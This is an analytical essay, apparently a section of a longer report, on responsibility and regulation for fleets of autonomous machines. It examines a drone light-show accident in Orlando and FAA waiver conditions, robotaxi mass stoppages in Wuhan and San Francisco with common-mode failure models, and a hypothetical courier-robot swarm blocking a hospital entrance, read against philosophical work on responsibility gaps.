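The pilot is not on this list, although the NTSB's probable cause names only the pilot. The omission is consistent with that finding, because an employer usually has to answer for its employees' negligence, and a company is better able than a pilot to pay for a lifetime of medical care. No one has sued the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that permitted the flight.

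The suit seeks compensation and a jury trial on all issues. WDBO's September 2026 story reports neither a verdict nor a settlement. If the case reaches a jury, the lawyers will have to establish the cause from the underlying facts, because federal law keeps the NTSB's probable-cause findings out of damages suits.

Those facts are better preserved than in Melbourne. Every drone recorded data on a memory card, and the NTSB's laboratory received the cards from about 43 of the 48 affected drones. However, much of the early account came from Sky Elements, an interested party, which reported the 7-degree rotation after reviewing the logs. The NTSB did not travel to the scene.

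Nothing in the findings points to a defective motor or airframe, which helps Uvify, whose drones flew where the plan sent them. SPH Engineering is more exposed, because its customers could ask why the software accepted a show centre 5 metres away from the drones. The NTSB has not blamed the software, and a court might well decide that entering the right coordinates was the pilot's job. The dispute over the missing wind alarm in Melbourne is the same. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, the injured person would have to prove a defect but not negligence.

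The city's share of the responsibility depends on how much it could reasonably leave to others. Its contract called for the drones to fly above the lake and away from the crowd, according to WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones*. The city might argue that it hired a specialist with federal permission and had no way to check the heading of a show on a laptop. But it chose a park full of families, and it could have asked how far a drone would travel if it left the lake.

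Several organisations each controlled part of the outcome, so the problem is how to divide responsibility among them, not a responsibility gap.

### How the United States permits one pilot to fly hundreds of drones

Small drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. Section 107.35 forbids anyone from acting as pilot in command or visual observer for more than one drone at a time, so every drone show flown under Part 107 needs a waiver. The operator applies by describing the operation and explaining how it will control the risks. If the FAA finds that the operator can fly safely on those terms, it issues a certificate with conditions attached. The agency told ABC News that it reviews each drone-show application to make sure that people in the air and on the ground will be safe (*FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*).

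The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver within days of the accident. Asked whether the suspension would last until the NTSB finished its investigation, an FAA spokesperson replied that "safety will determine the suspension timeline", according to FOX 35 Orlando's *New details emerge about Lake Eola drone show mishap*. At least five large shows were cancelled as a result, DroneXL reports.

KennythePirate's *Will Drones Return to Universal Orlando's Nighttime Show* (2025) reported that by April 2025 Sky Elements had a new waiver to fly at the Universal Orlando theme park. The suspension had lasted less than four months for that site, while the investigation took another 17. By then the company had proposed three changes to the FAA: more time on site before a show, an on-call chief pilot or second in command to verify that the crew had completed every step, and more training for pilots. Although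 the FAA took part in the investigation and did not need the final report to learn what had gone wrong, it let the company fly again before anyone had officially established the cause.

A later waiver shows what the regulator now asks of the same company. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), signed on 28 August 2026, allowed one pilot in command to fly up to 18,825 drones near Blue Ridge, Texas, between 26 September and 31 October. It is not the waiver under which Sky Elements flew in Orlando, so it does not show which rules the company followed or broke there. But several of its 38 conditions bear directly on what happened at Lake Eola:

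| Problem in Orlando | Condition in the 2026 waiver |
|---|---|
| Nobody independently checked the settings | A second certified pilot must agree to the final plan, and both must sign the checklist |
| An adjustment did not reach every drone | Any change that could affect the flight or the safety areas requires a new checklist and the agreement of the company's responsible person |
| The launch file may not have been sent | The crew must upload the flight plan to each drone |
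| The fence was too close to spectators | A restricted area must begin at the hard fence, with its width based on how far a drone could travel after losing power, allowing for height, speed and wind |
| The pilot decided whether to stop | Set numbers of failures oblige the pilot to stop |

The checklist condition offers limited protection, because two people who read the same wrong number on the same laptop may both sign. For some drones, the company may also replace the second pilot with a "Virtual Co-Pilot" process from its own handbook. If that means someone on the phone, that person could also miss an error, as happened in the Melbourne accident, when a colleague on the phone accepted a show that was 6 metres too high.

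The stopping rules are the bigger change. The pilot must hold the show and land the drones if five or more behave abnormally, not counting those that enter an emergency mode as intended. The whole show must land immediately if three drones hit the hard fence, if any drone catches fire in flight, or if two collide without triggering a normal emergency response. Under these rules, the Orlando pilot would have had to land the fleet. The rules remove the discretion he used, but they also protect pilots, who can cite them when a client wants the show to continue.

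But the rule does not make landing safe. If the Orlando pilot was right that pausing would have been more dangerous, requiring a pause would have made matters worse. The waiver partly addresses this by requiring the company to keep the emergency commands in its application available at all times and to test unusual shows, including any with more drones than before, in a closed area before the public sees them. The application determines whether those tests include stopping a full fleet in the middle of a show.

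The thresholds are also fixed numbers, although fleet sizes vary enormously. Suppose one drone in a thousand behaves abnormally during a show and the faults are independent. A fleet of 500 would then reach the limit of five about once in 6,000 shows. A fleet of 18,825 would have about 19 abnormal drones in a typical show and would almost always have to land. To finish 95 shows out of 100, the larger fleet would need a fault rate of about one in 10,000. The FAA may want this stricter standard for larger fleets, since more drones can hurt more people. But the fixed limit also puts the pilot of a very large show under pressure to classify odd behaviour as an intended emergency response, which does not count toward the limit.

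Other conditions are nearly impossible for people to meet at this scale. The waiver requires one visual observer for every 500 drones, so a full show needs 38. The pilot and observers must be able to determine each drone's position, height and direction of flight relative to people and obstacles. An observer can see whether a block of 500 lights holds its shape, but cannot follow 500 separate machines. The pilot must also ensure that one drone's failure does not interfere with any other drone, which depends on the designers of the aircraft and software. After a collision, this condition would make the pilot answerable for something they could not have prevented.

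On paper, accountability is clear. The waiver names a responsible person at the company who answers to the FAA for the safe conduct of the flights, and the FAA can cancel the waiver if the company breaches any condition. The company must also report every quarter how many drones dropped out, how many collided and how many people were injured. These figures would let the FAA spot a company whose drones fail unusually often. They would not include near misses, such as a wrong show centre corrected a minute before launch, which would be the best warning of another accident like the one in Orlando.

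### Part 108 and the comparison with Australia

Waivers suit a business that puts on one show at a time better than a delivery company that flies over a whole city every day. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their crew's sight. Under that draft, companies would hold standing permits or certificates. An operations supervisor would have overall responsibility for a company's flights, and flight coordinators would monitor them and intervene when necessary. A company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 active drones, and a larger operation would need a certificate, which would bring closer scrutiny.

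The limit of 100 applies to the company, so it does not determine how many drones one coordinator can safely watch. The draft was not written for light shows, which take place in view of their crews, so it would not have replaced the waiver in Orlando.

Australia also permits light shows through exceptions to a ban, but the Texas waiver covers one site for five weeks, while the approval behind the Melbourne show was national and lasted a year. Like that approval, the waiver relies heavily on the company's own documents, and it refers to the waiver application more than a dozen times for matters such as training, simulation and emergency commands. The clearest difference is that the Australian conditions, unlike the waiver, set no number of failures at which the pilot had to stop the show.

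## The robotaxi fleets that stopped in Wuhan and San Francisco

Unlike drone light shows, which last a few minutes above ground that the operator has cleared, robotaxis carry passengers all day in ordinary traffic, and some companies run hundreds of them in one city. They are fleets of complex vehicles rather than robot swarms, and each vehicle drives itself with support from a company centre. They matter here because few other civil systems put so many autonomous machines into public space at once. Twice within four months, many of them stopped in the road on a single evening. In San Francisco the cars had not broken down, and in Wuhan they probably had not either.

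### The evening of 31 March in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about driverless cars blocking the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, cites a traffic police officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more.

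Baidu does not publish the size of its fleet. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the best available figure for the city, more than 1,000 cars, which seems to date from late 2024. On those numbers, the failure stopped up to a tenth of the fleet and a larger share of the cars on the road that evening.

Many of the cars stopped in moving traffic, some on ring roads and elevated highways. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending them, although police reported no injuries. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang describes how a car carrying a passenger, Lu Guanggu, stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed his trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could have opened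 the door, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. His 20-minute journey took almost two hours.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal iFeng, states as fact that the link to the cloud broke and that the cars responded with their "minimal-risk strategy", which was to stop where they were. Lu's account fits this explanation, because his car could still drive off the main carriageway once the emergency call system had responded.

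Stopping is a reasonable safe state for one car with a faulty sensor on a quiet street, but a poor one on an elevated ring road. It is worse when a hundred cars stop at once, because the traffic jam delays the staff and police who have to reach them. Zhu thought the cars should at least have pulled over.

### What the authorities suspended and changed

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended the whole Wuhan service. Three national agencies, including the industry ministry, then called in officials from the cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told local governments to review their own operations, as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The authorities also stopped issuing new licences for cars that drive without human help. This prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets,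 starting pilots or entering new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

The freeze lasted about three months. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* names Momenta as one of the first companies to receive a new permit. Momenta announced the permit, for trials in Shenzhen, on 21 July. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

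Apollo Go's return to Wuhan was slower. In August, users could again call cars in three outlying districts, though users in one district waited a long time without getting a ride, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that in November the local authorities still described the company as testing on roads in one zone to prepare for a phased commercial return.

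The public has learned very little about the cause. On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that authorities would publish the results of the investigation and the corrections they had required. Five months later, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had not disclosed what triggered the failure or how it had changed its system. Huxiu's November article still describes the event only as an abnormal stop of several cars. Australian investigators published far more about the loss of 427 drones than anyone has about the Wuhan failure, which trapped people in traffic.

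The clearest change is in the rules for vehicles. China was already preparing its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, and the draft completed in June addresses this kind of failure. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must handle the situation with its own systems rather than leave it to remote staff. The industry ministry presented the standard on 4 August, and it takes effect on 1 July, presumably in 2027. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a China Daily report, adds that manufacturers must run a risk management system and test in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads before they deploy.

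### How a cautious rule overloaded Waymo's staff

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless taxis on the streets.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it crosses. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution when it was starting out. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and cars waiting at junctions for an answer added to the congestion.

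In a made-up example, ten assistants are free and each request takes one minute, so they can answer ten a minute. On a normal evening, a fleet of 800 cars sends four requests a minute, and nobody waits. In a blackout, the same fleet sends 15 a minute, so the backlog grows by five a minute. If requests keep coming at that rate, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. A fleet of 100 cars following the same rule in the same blackout would send about two requests a minute and never form a queue. Asking for help delays a single car very little, so engineers who test cars one at a time or in a small fleet have no reason to change the rule.

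The estimate of how many robots one operator can supervise has the same weakness, because it assumes that robots need help one at a time. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Just over 800 cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., or about 11 for each assistant. That ratio may be adequate on an ordinary day. Even the 7,000 crossings look manageable when averaged over those hours, at about 11 a minute. The requests must therefore have come in bursts, or far fewer than 70 people were available for San Francisco, or each request took several minutes. Waymo has not published the data that would show which explanation is right.

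The extent of the stoppage became public slowly. At a January hearing of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, a judge asked how many cars had stopped. Waymo's lawyer replied that even the number was a trade secret, because someone could combine it with a map of the blackout to work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). By a city hearing on 2 March, the number of stoppages was known to be 1,593. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the count of stoppages, since only about 800 cars were there, each stopping about twice on average.

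During the blackout, someone had to retrieve a Waymo car at least 63 times. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. The company paused the service and had its cars pull over and park. Its managers told the city that it had not done so earlier because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic.

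Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars when there is a power cut, so that they ask human assistants for confirmation less often when crossing dark junctions. This prevents the overload by removing some of the human checks. This may well be worthwhile, but 7,000 successful crossings do not prove it, because an assistant had confirmed some of them. Waymo could support the change by publishing how often its assistants had overruled a car.

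### Common-mode failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe common-mode failures with the beta-factor model, which they developed for nuclear power plants in the 1970s. Let *λ* be the rate at which one unit fails, and *β* the share of those failures that have a shared cause. The model splits the rate in two:

- failures of one unit alone: (1 − *β*)*λ*
- failures of all units together: *βλ*

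Suppose each car stops once every 1,000 hours, and 1 per cent of stops have a shared cause. The whole fleet then stops 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 times an hour, or once every 100,000 hours. With cars on the road around the clock, that is about every 11 years. If 10 per cent of stops have a shared cause, the fleet stops every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months.

The formula for shared failures does not include the number of cars, so these failures stop a fleet of 10,000 as often as a fleet of ten. A city can clear ten stopped cars in an evening, but 10,000 would take much longer.

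The model also rules out coincidence in Wuhan. If 1,000 cars each stop once every 1,000 hours on average, about one car stops every hour. If each stop takes an hour to clear, about one car is stopped at any moment. The chance of 100 independent stops overlapping is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. The stops must have had a shared cause, whatever the investigators eventually publish.

*β* is very hard to measure. A fleet in which 1 per cent of stops have a shared cause has a 92 per cent chance of going a year without a fleet-wide stop. At 10 per cent, the chance is still 42 per cent, so a year without one hardly distinguishes the two. To be 95 per cent confident that fleet-wide stops come less than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need about 34 years without one. The average number of stops per car would not help a regulator tell the fleets apart either, because each car stops once in 1,000 hours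 in both cases. The regulator would need to know how many cars had stopped at the same time.

The simple form of the model assumes that a shared cause stops every unit. The Wuhan failure seems to have stopped only part of the fleet, which more elaborate versions of the model can describe. The San Francisco failure fits the model less well. The power cut was a shared cause, but it did not disable the cars, and most crossings succeeded. The support that the cars shared failed because too many of them needed it at once. In such a case, the size of the fleet does affect how often it stops, since an outage that 100 cars would get through can overwhelm the staff supporting 800.

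### Whether a decentralised swarm would avoid this

The claim by Winfield and colleagues that a swarm has no common-mode failure point is true of one kind of shared cause, which happens to be the one that probably stopped the cars in Wuhan. The others remain:

| Shared cause | Centrally supported fleet | Decentralised swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Server, or the link to it | Can stop every car that depends on it | No server to lose |
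| Software | The same error is in every car | The same error is in every robot |
| Maps and settings | One wrong value can reach every car | The same, if the robots carry a map or a boundary |
| Radio | Cars lose remote help | Robots lose contact with their neighbours |
| Weather | Affects all cars in the area | Affects all robots in the area |

Software is the hardest of these to dismiss. If delivery robots accept messages from their neighbours only when a security certificate is valid, and all the certificates expire at midnight, every robot will then start ignoring the others. Local control does not help, because each robot makes the same mistake on its own. A company could lower *β* by running different software on different robots, but it would then have to test how each version, and each mixture of versions, affects the group.

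A swarm that delivers parcels in a city will almost certainly carry a map, and if the map wrongly marks a bridge as closed, every robot takes the same detour. In Orlando, a wrong setting similarly moved the boundary for the whole fleet. A swarm that navigates purely by local sensing may need no map, and is safer in that respect.

Many swarms depend on radio more than robotaxis do. A robotaxi that loses its link can in principle keep driving, as the Chinese standard will require, but robots that coordinate by radio can no longer act as a group without it. Interference can cut off all of them at once. Bad weather, like the wind in Melbourne, can also affect every robot, whether or not they are networked.

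So decentralisation lowers *β*, but not to zero. If the server accounts for half of the shared causes, removing it reduces *β* from 10 per cent to 5, and the time between fleet-wide stops rises from 14 months to 27. The beta-factor model also leaves out swarm failures in which one faulty robot holds back or misleads its neighbours. Removing the centre has a drawback too, because Waymo relied on it to finally get its cars off the road in San Francisco.

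### Licensing the vehicle or the fleet

On paper, regulators in both countries already license a company's operations as well as its vehicles. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run its cars without drivers, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers in them. In China, a company needs approval for the roads it uses, for charging fares and for each addition to its fleet, according to Huxiu. The freeze in April worked because the authorities could refuse those additions.

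Most of the safety evidence, however, concerns how well one car drives. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo's representative cited an 88 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That figure can be accurate and still leave out the effects of the blackout, because crash statistics don't count an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes behind a stationary car. The Chinese standard, as China Daily describes it, also places its duties on the manufacturer and the vehicle. Requiring each car to cope without its link would remove one shared cause of failure, but China Daily mentions no limit on how many cars may stop at once and no deadline for companies to clear them.

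Several people have proposed rules for the fleet as a whole. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, 2025). He and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Their proposal fits what happened in San Francisco, where the rule about asking for help had been adequate when the fleet was smaller.

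At the CPUC hearing, the service workers' union SEIU called for a power to suspend a whole fleet's permit while someone independent of the company investigates, and for milder measures such as restricting a fleet to certain hours or weather. A taxi drivers' representative doubted that any company could keep enough remote staff for an emergency. Both represent drivers who compete with robotaxis, but the backlog supports the point about staffing. The union has since filed a formal complaint against Waymo, and the complaint was before a judge on 30 June (CPUC, 2026).

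A permit for the fleet could require a drill. At a quiet hour, the company would cut the link to, say, a hundred cars without passengers, show that they leave the traffic lanes, and report how long it takes to recover any that don't. It would also have to show that its staff can cope when every car in a district needs help at once. The permit could set a number of simultaneous stops at which the company must act, as the American waiver for the Texas light shows does. For robotaxis, the required action should be to pull over and park, because ordering the cars to halt would repeat what happened in Wuhan.

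Suspension is a cruder tool. It applied even to companies that had suffered no outage, which is defensible if their cars depend on a central link in the same way. Outside Wuhan, however, it stopped only the growth of fleets, and Baidu continued to carry passengers. Baidu's driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170 per cent between the second and third quarters of the year. If the fault lay in a cloud system that serves several cities, suspending the service in Wuhan alone left the others exposed until Baidu had repaired it. No cause has been published, so nobody outside the company and the authorities can tell whether the fault lay in such a system.

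## Who is responsible when a delivery swarm blocks a hospital entrance

When robotaxis blocked roads in Wuhan and San Francisco, it was clear which company had to explain it, because Baidu and Waymo each ran their whole fleet. A decentralised swarm may have many owners and no central operator. Winfield and colleagues describe a swarm of courier robots that belong to local communities, and they list robots gathering at a hospital entrance as one of its risks. The invented case below builds on that risk. It can be used to test arguments about responsibility, but not to estimate how likely such a blockage is.

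In the scenario of Winfield and colleagues, each building or neighbourhood owns some robots. A resident calls one to carry a parcel or a pastry, and on longer trips it hands the item to a robot from the next community. Suppose that six neighbourhoods own 500 robots between them, and that every robot follows four rules:

1. Carry the item towards its destination.
2. To hand an item on, wait where other robots are already waiting, because a partner will turn up sooner there.
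3. Keep one metre away from other robots.
4. Stop when a vehicle comes close.

Each rule the robots follow is sensible for a single robot. One afternoon, a few robots carrying flowers for patients wait in the ambulance bay, which is six metres square. Others join them because robots are already there. When an ambulance arrives, 36 robots fill the bay, one per square metre. They detect the ambulance and stop. A porter needs ten seconds to carry each one away, so the ambulance waits six minutes, and the patient inside suffers lasting harm. The logs later show that every robot worked as specified.

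The swarm might even have met the limit that Abeywickrama and colleagues set for their cloakroom swarm, which allows less than 10 per cent of the robots to stand still outside the delivery site. Thirty-six robots out of 500 is about 7 per cent, and the limit does not restrict where outside that site they stand.

### Four senses of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on artificial intelligence, separates three senses of the word with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If a fly in her eye made her stumble, she is only causally responsible. If she dropped it on purpose, she is morally responsible too. She also has a role responsibility, which includes checking her tubes for cracks. The chapter leaves out legal responsibility, which has to be added for the hospital case:

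| Sense | Question | Answer at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Who or what contributed to the delay? | The robots, the designers of the waiting rule, the owners and the senders |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Disputed |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The hospital's for the bay; perhaps nobody's for the swarm as a whole |
| Legal | Who must pay or face a penalty? | Depends on the law |

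The law can make a company pay for a harm even if nobody deserves blame, as European product law sometimes does. A patient harmed because a swarm blocked the hospital entrance could therefore be compensated even if no one is morally responsible.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. At the hospital, these would mean, respectively, that nobody deserves blame, that nobody can explain the event to the family, that no public body has to answer for it, and that nobody had taken on the duty to prevent it. One gap can exist without the others. For example, good logs might let an engineer explain every movement of the robots even if nobody had done anything wrong.

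### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the classic argument about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar one about autonomous weapons. Adapted to the hospital, it runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody controlled or foresaw the crowd of robots in the ambulance bay.
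3. Robots cannot be morally responsible.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for the delay.

Matthias draws the premise about control from everyday practice. By describing what a machine will do in an operating manual, the maker passes control of it to the user. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is, because candles don't normally explode. By this rule, the six neighbourhoods should answer for the blocked bay, since every robot behaved as its manual describes. But the manual covers only what one robot does, not what 500 do together, so it never gave the owners control over the group.

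Matthias bases the premise that nobody controlled or foresaw the outcome on machines that change their own rules during use. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its settings since it left the factory. The courier robots do not learn, so their rules have not changed since they were supplied, and anyone who has the code can run it in a simulator. The code leaves out only the pattern that the robots form together. The premise is therefore weaker for this swarm than for a learning machine, and its strength depends on how hard the pattern was to discover beforehand.

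Sparrow argues that robots cannot be morally responsible for a wrong, because whoever is responsible could deserve punishment, and punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or give it electric shocks, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. Nothing suggests that a courier robot can suffer in this way, or that 500 of them can as a group.

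The rest of Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act for their own reasons and can revise their aims, so it does not apply to courier robots. Blaming the programmers of such a machine, he writes, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, he accepts a comparison with long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire knows that shells may land off target and remains responsible when they do. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes a weaker, "emergent" kind of autonomy, in which a robot's behaviour depends on unpredictable sensor data and on reasoning with probabilities. Courier robots have at most this kind, so by Sparrow's reasoning whoever releases them is responsible when they behave unexpectedly, as the artillery officer is for stray shells.

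Even if all the premises hold, the blocked bay may be an accident. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. The blocked bay is a responsibility gap only if someone ought to answer for it. Sparrow thinks that in war, respect for the enemy requires someone to answer for deaths, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Parcel delivery has no such rule, but part of the reasoning applies. The owners put the robots on the street for their own convenience, while the patient gained nothing from them and never agreed to the risk. *Consent Chain Degradation* calls it a "consent gap" when no identifiable consent covers what a robot physically does. Senders agreed to the deliveries and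 the neighbourhoods agreed to the handovers, but the hospital never agreed to robots waiting in its ambulance bay.

### Foreseeing the kind of accident

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible for harm caused by a machine they could not control at the time. In its example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver is still responsible, because they knew a seizure might happen and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to owners of autonomous machines, who cannot know when or where an accident will happen but can and should know what kinds of accident are possible.

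On this view, the neighbourhoods have a poor excuse even if none of the six foresaw the crowd, because anyone who looked into the risks of courier swarms could have foreseen it. Winfield and colleagues warned about hospital entrances in January 2025, and Abeywickrama and colleagues had listed blocked routes as a hazard two years earlier.

However, almost any accident is foreseeable if it is described loosely enough. People who lend a neighbour a ladder know that ladders can injure people, but that does not make them responsible for every fall. Matthias also argues that statistical foresight does not answer the question of responsibility. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that does not rule out errors.

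A reasonable test of whether a problem was foreseeable is whether a careful owner would have known enough to take specific precautions. Knowing only that something may go wrong is not enough. The crowd at the hospital was foreseeable because an owner who knew that robots gather where other robots wait could have checked the busiest doors in the city and marked the ambulance bay as closed on the robots' maps.

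That still does not settle how much blame anyone deserves. A driver who has had no seizure for ten years and whose doctor has approved driving may owe the cyclist an explanation and compensation without having done anything wrong. Likewise, an owner who blocked the robots from every hospital entrance shown on the map, but missed a temporary one, took a risk that most people would accept.

### Whether the group is easier to predict than the robot

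In a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Daniel Trusilo argues that individual drones in a swarm can be less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. If the same is true of courier robots, the claim that nobody could foresee the crowd is weaker, because a planner may know how many robots will be at the hospital at a given time without knowing where each one will be.

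This works well as long as the robots arrive independently of one another. Suppose that, on average, one robot arrives at the bay every minute and stays for five minutes, so about five are there at a typical moment. The chance of finding 15 or more at any given moment is then about 1 in 4,400.

The courier robots, however, attract one another. Let *m* be the average number of robots in the bay, and *r* the average number of others that one robot attracts during its stay. In a simple model with random arrivals and departures, the variance of the number in the bay is

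*m* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0, the variance is 5, and the number of robots in the bay usually stays within two or three of the average. If *r* is 0.8, four out of five robots come only because others are there. The average can still be five, but the variance is now 25, and the chance of finding 15 or more robots rises to about 1 in 18. If *r* goes above 1, as it might on a busy afternoon, the crowd grows until the bay is full. The attraction that helps robots find partners for a handover also makes the group harder to predict.

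Trusilo's post contains no test of the claim, which concerns how reliably a swarm achieves its objective, not how predictable its side effects are. The courier swarm could deliver 99 out of 100 parcels on time on the day it blocked the ambulance. Still, a developer can measure *r* by counting how many robots join a waiting one. This makes the risk of a crowd predictable, though not whether one will form on a particular afternoon, and raises the question of whether anyone measured *r*.

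### Whether the fault lies in the release

If nobody had control of the swarm when it blocked the entrance, the people who released it may be to blame for that decision, over which they had full control, rather than for anything that happened on the day. Not knowing about the danger is no excuse if they should have known, just as drivers who run a red light cannot plead that they had never heard of the rule. Matthias himself allows that a maker may be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning about their dangers, although he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a lift does.

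The neighbourhoods may also have been careless about staffing. Abeywickrama and colleagues include a sample requirement that a trained person monitor between 5 and 20 robots at a time. At that ratio, five hundred robots would need between 25 and 100 people, which is more than six residents' committees are likely to provide. The requirement was for a cloakroom, and a courier swarm might manage with fewer. But if the swarm had no monitors at all, nobody could have noticed the bay filling up.

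But careful tests might have found nothing. Suppose the developer ran a pilot with 100 robots instead of the full 500. A waiting robot would then attract about a fifth as many others, so *r* would fall from 0.8 to 0.16. Four or more robots would be in the bay only about 0.1% of the time, and the developer would see no sign of a crowd. A simulation of all 500 might reveal the problem, but the simulators in the cloakroom study underestimated how often robots blocked the fire exit. The developer is at fault only if tests that were reasonable at the time would have exposed the problem, and the accident alone doesn't show that they would have.

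It is also unclear exactly what the fault is. Owners in two cities might be equally careless in releasing the same untested swarm, but only one city might have an ambulance arrive while the swarm is blocking the hospital entrance. If the careless release is the whole fault, the owners in that city deserve no more blame than the others, and nobody is to blame for the patient's injury in particular. Many people would find this unsatisfactory, since they usually blame a careless driver more for hitting someone than for a near miss.

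### Whether a group can be responsible

The argument for a gap considers only individual people and robots. Groups make decisions too, sometimes ones that none of their members supports. Suppose one neighbourhood's committee has three members and has agreed to buy robots if a majority thinks that each of three conditions holds:

| Member | Tests good enough? | Routes suitable? | Enough staff? | Would this member buy? |
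|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | The committee buys |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each member can honestly say that they were against buying the robots, but the committee bought them, so it seems right to hold the committee responsible as a body. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that, in settings like this, only a dictatorship, in which a single person determines the decision, leaves no gap in responsibility and does not fragment it among the members. The proof concerns group decisions, not robots, but it means that communities cannot decide together about a swarm and also expect one member to be fully responsible for the result.

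Holding a group responsible makes most sense if it has a way of making decisions and can change them when someone points out a danger. A company or a committee meets this test. The six neighbourhoods each have a committee, but they have no way of making decisions together, and no body decided to put 500 robots on the same streets. Holding "the owners" responsible as a group therefore makes little more sense than holding everyone in a traffic jam responsible as a group.

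Collective responsibility can also be unfair to members. If the committee has to pay, the money comes from residents who may never have used a robot. The same problem arises in any organisation, since a fine on a company can cost blameless employees their bonuses. This unfairness is a reason to prefer remedies such as an apology and a duty to change the waiting rule, but it does not excuse the committee.

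The neighbourhoods could instead appoint one operator in advance to answer for the whole swarm. Longo warns that such arrangements can reduce responsibility to logs, reviews and authorisations that show control only on paper. An operator who cannot change the waiting rule or recall another neighbourhood's robots would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The appointment helps only if the neighbourhoods also give the operator those powers.

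### Whether there is a gap at all, and whether it matters

Sparrow discusses an officer who sends armed children into battle, where they kill civilians. Sparrow thinks that nobody is in control and nobody is responsible for those deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the same example and concludes that the officer is responsible, because he sent the children knowing what might follow.

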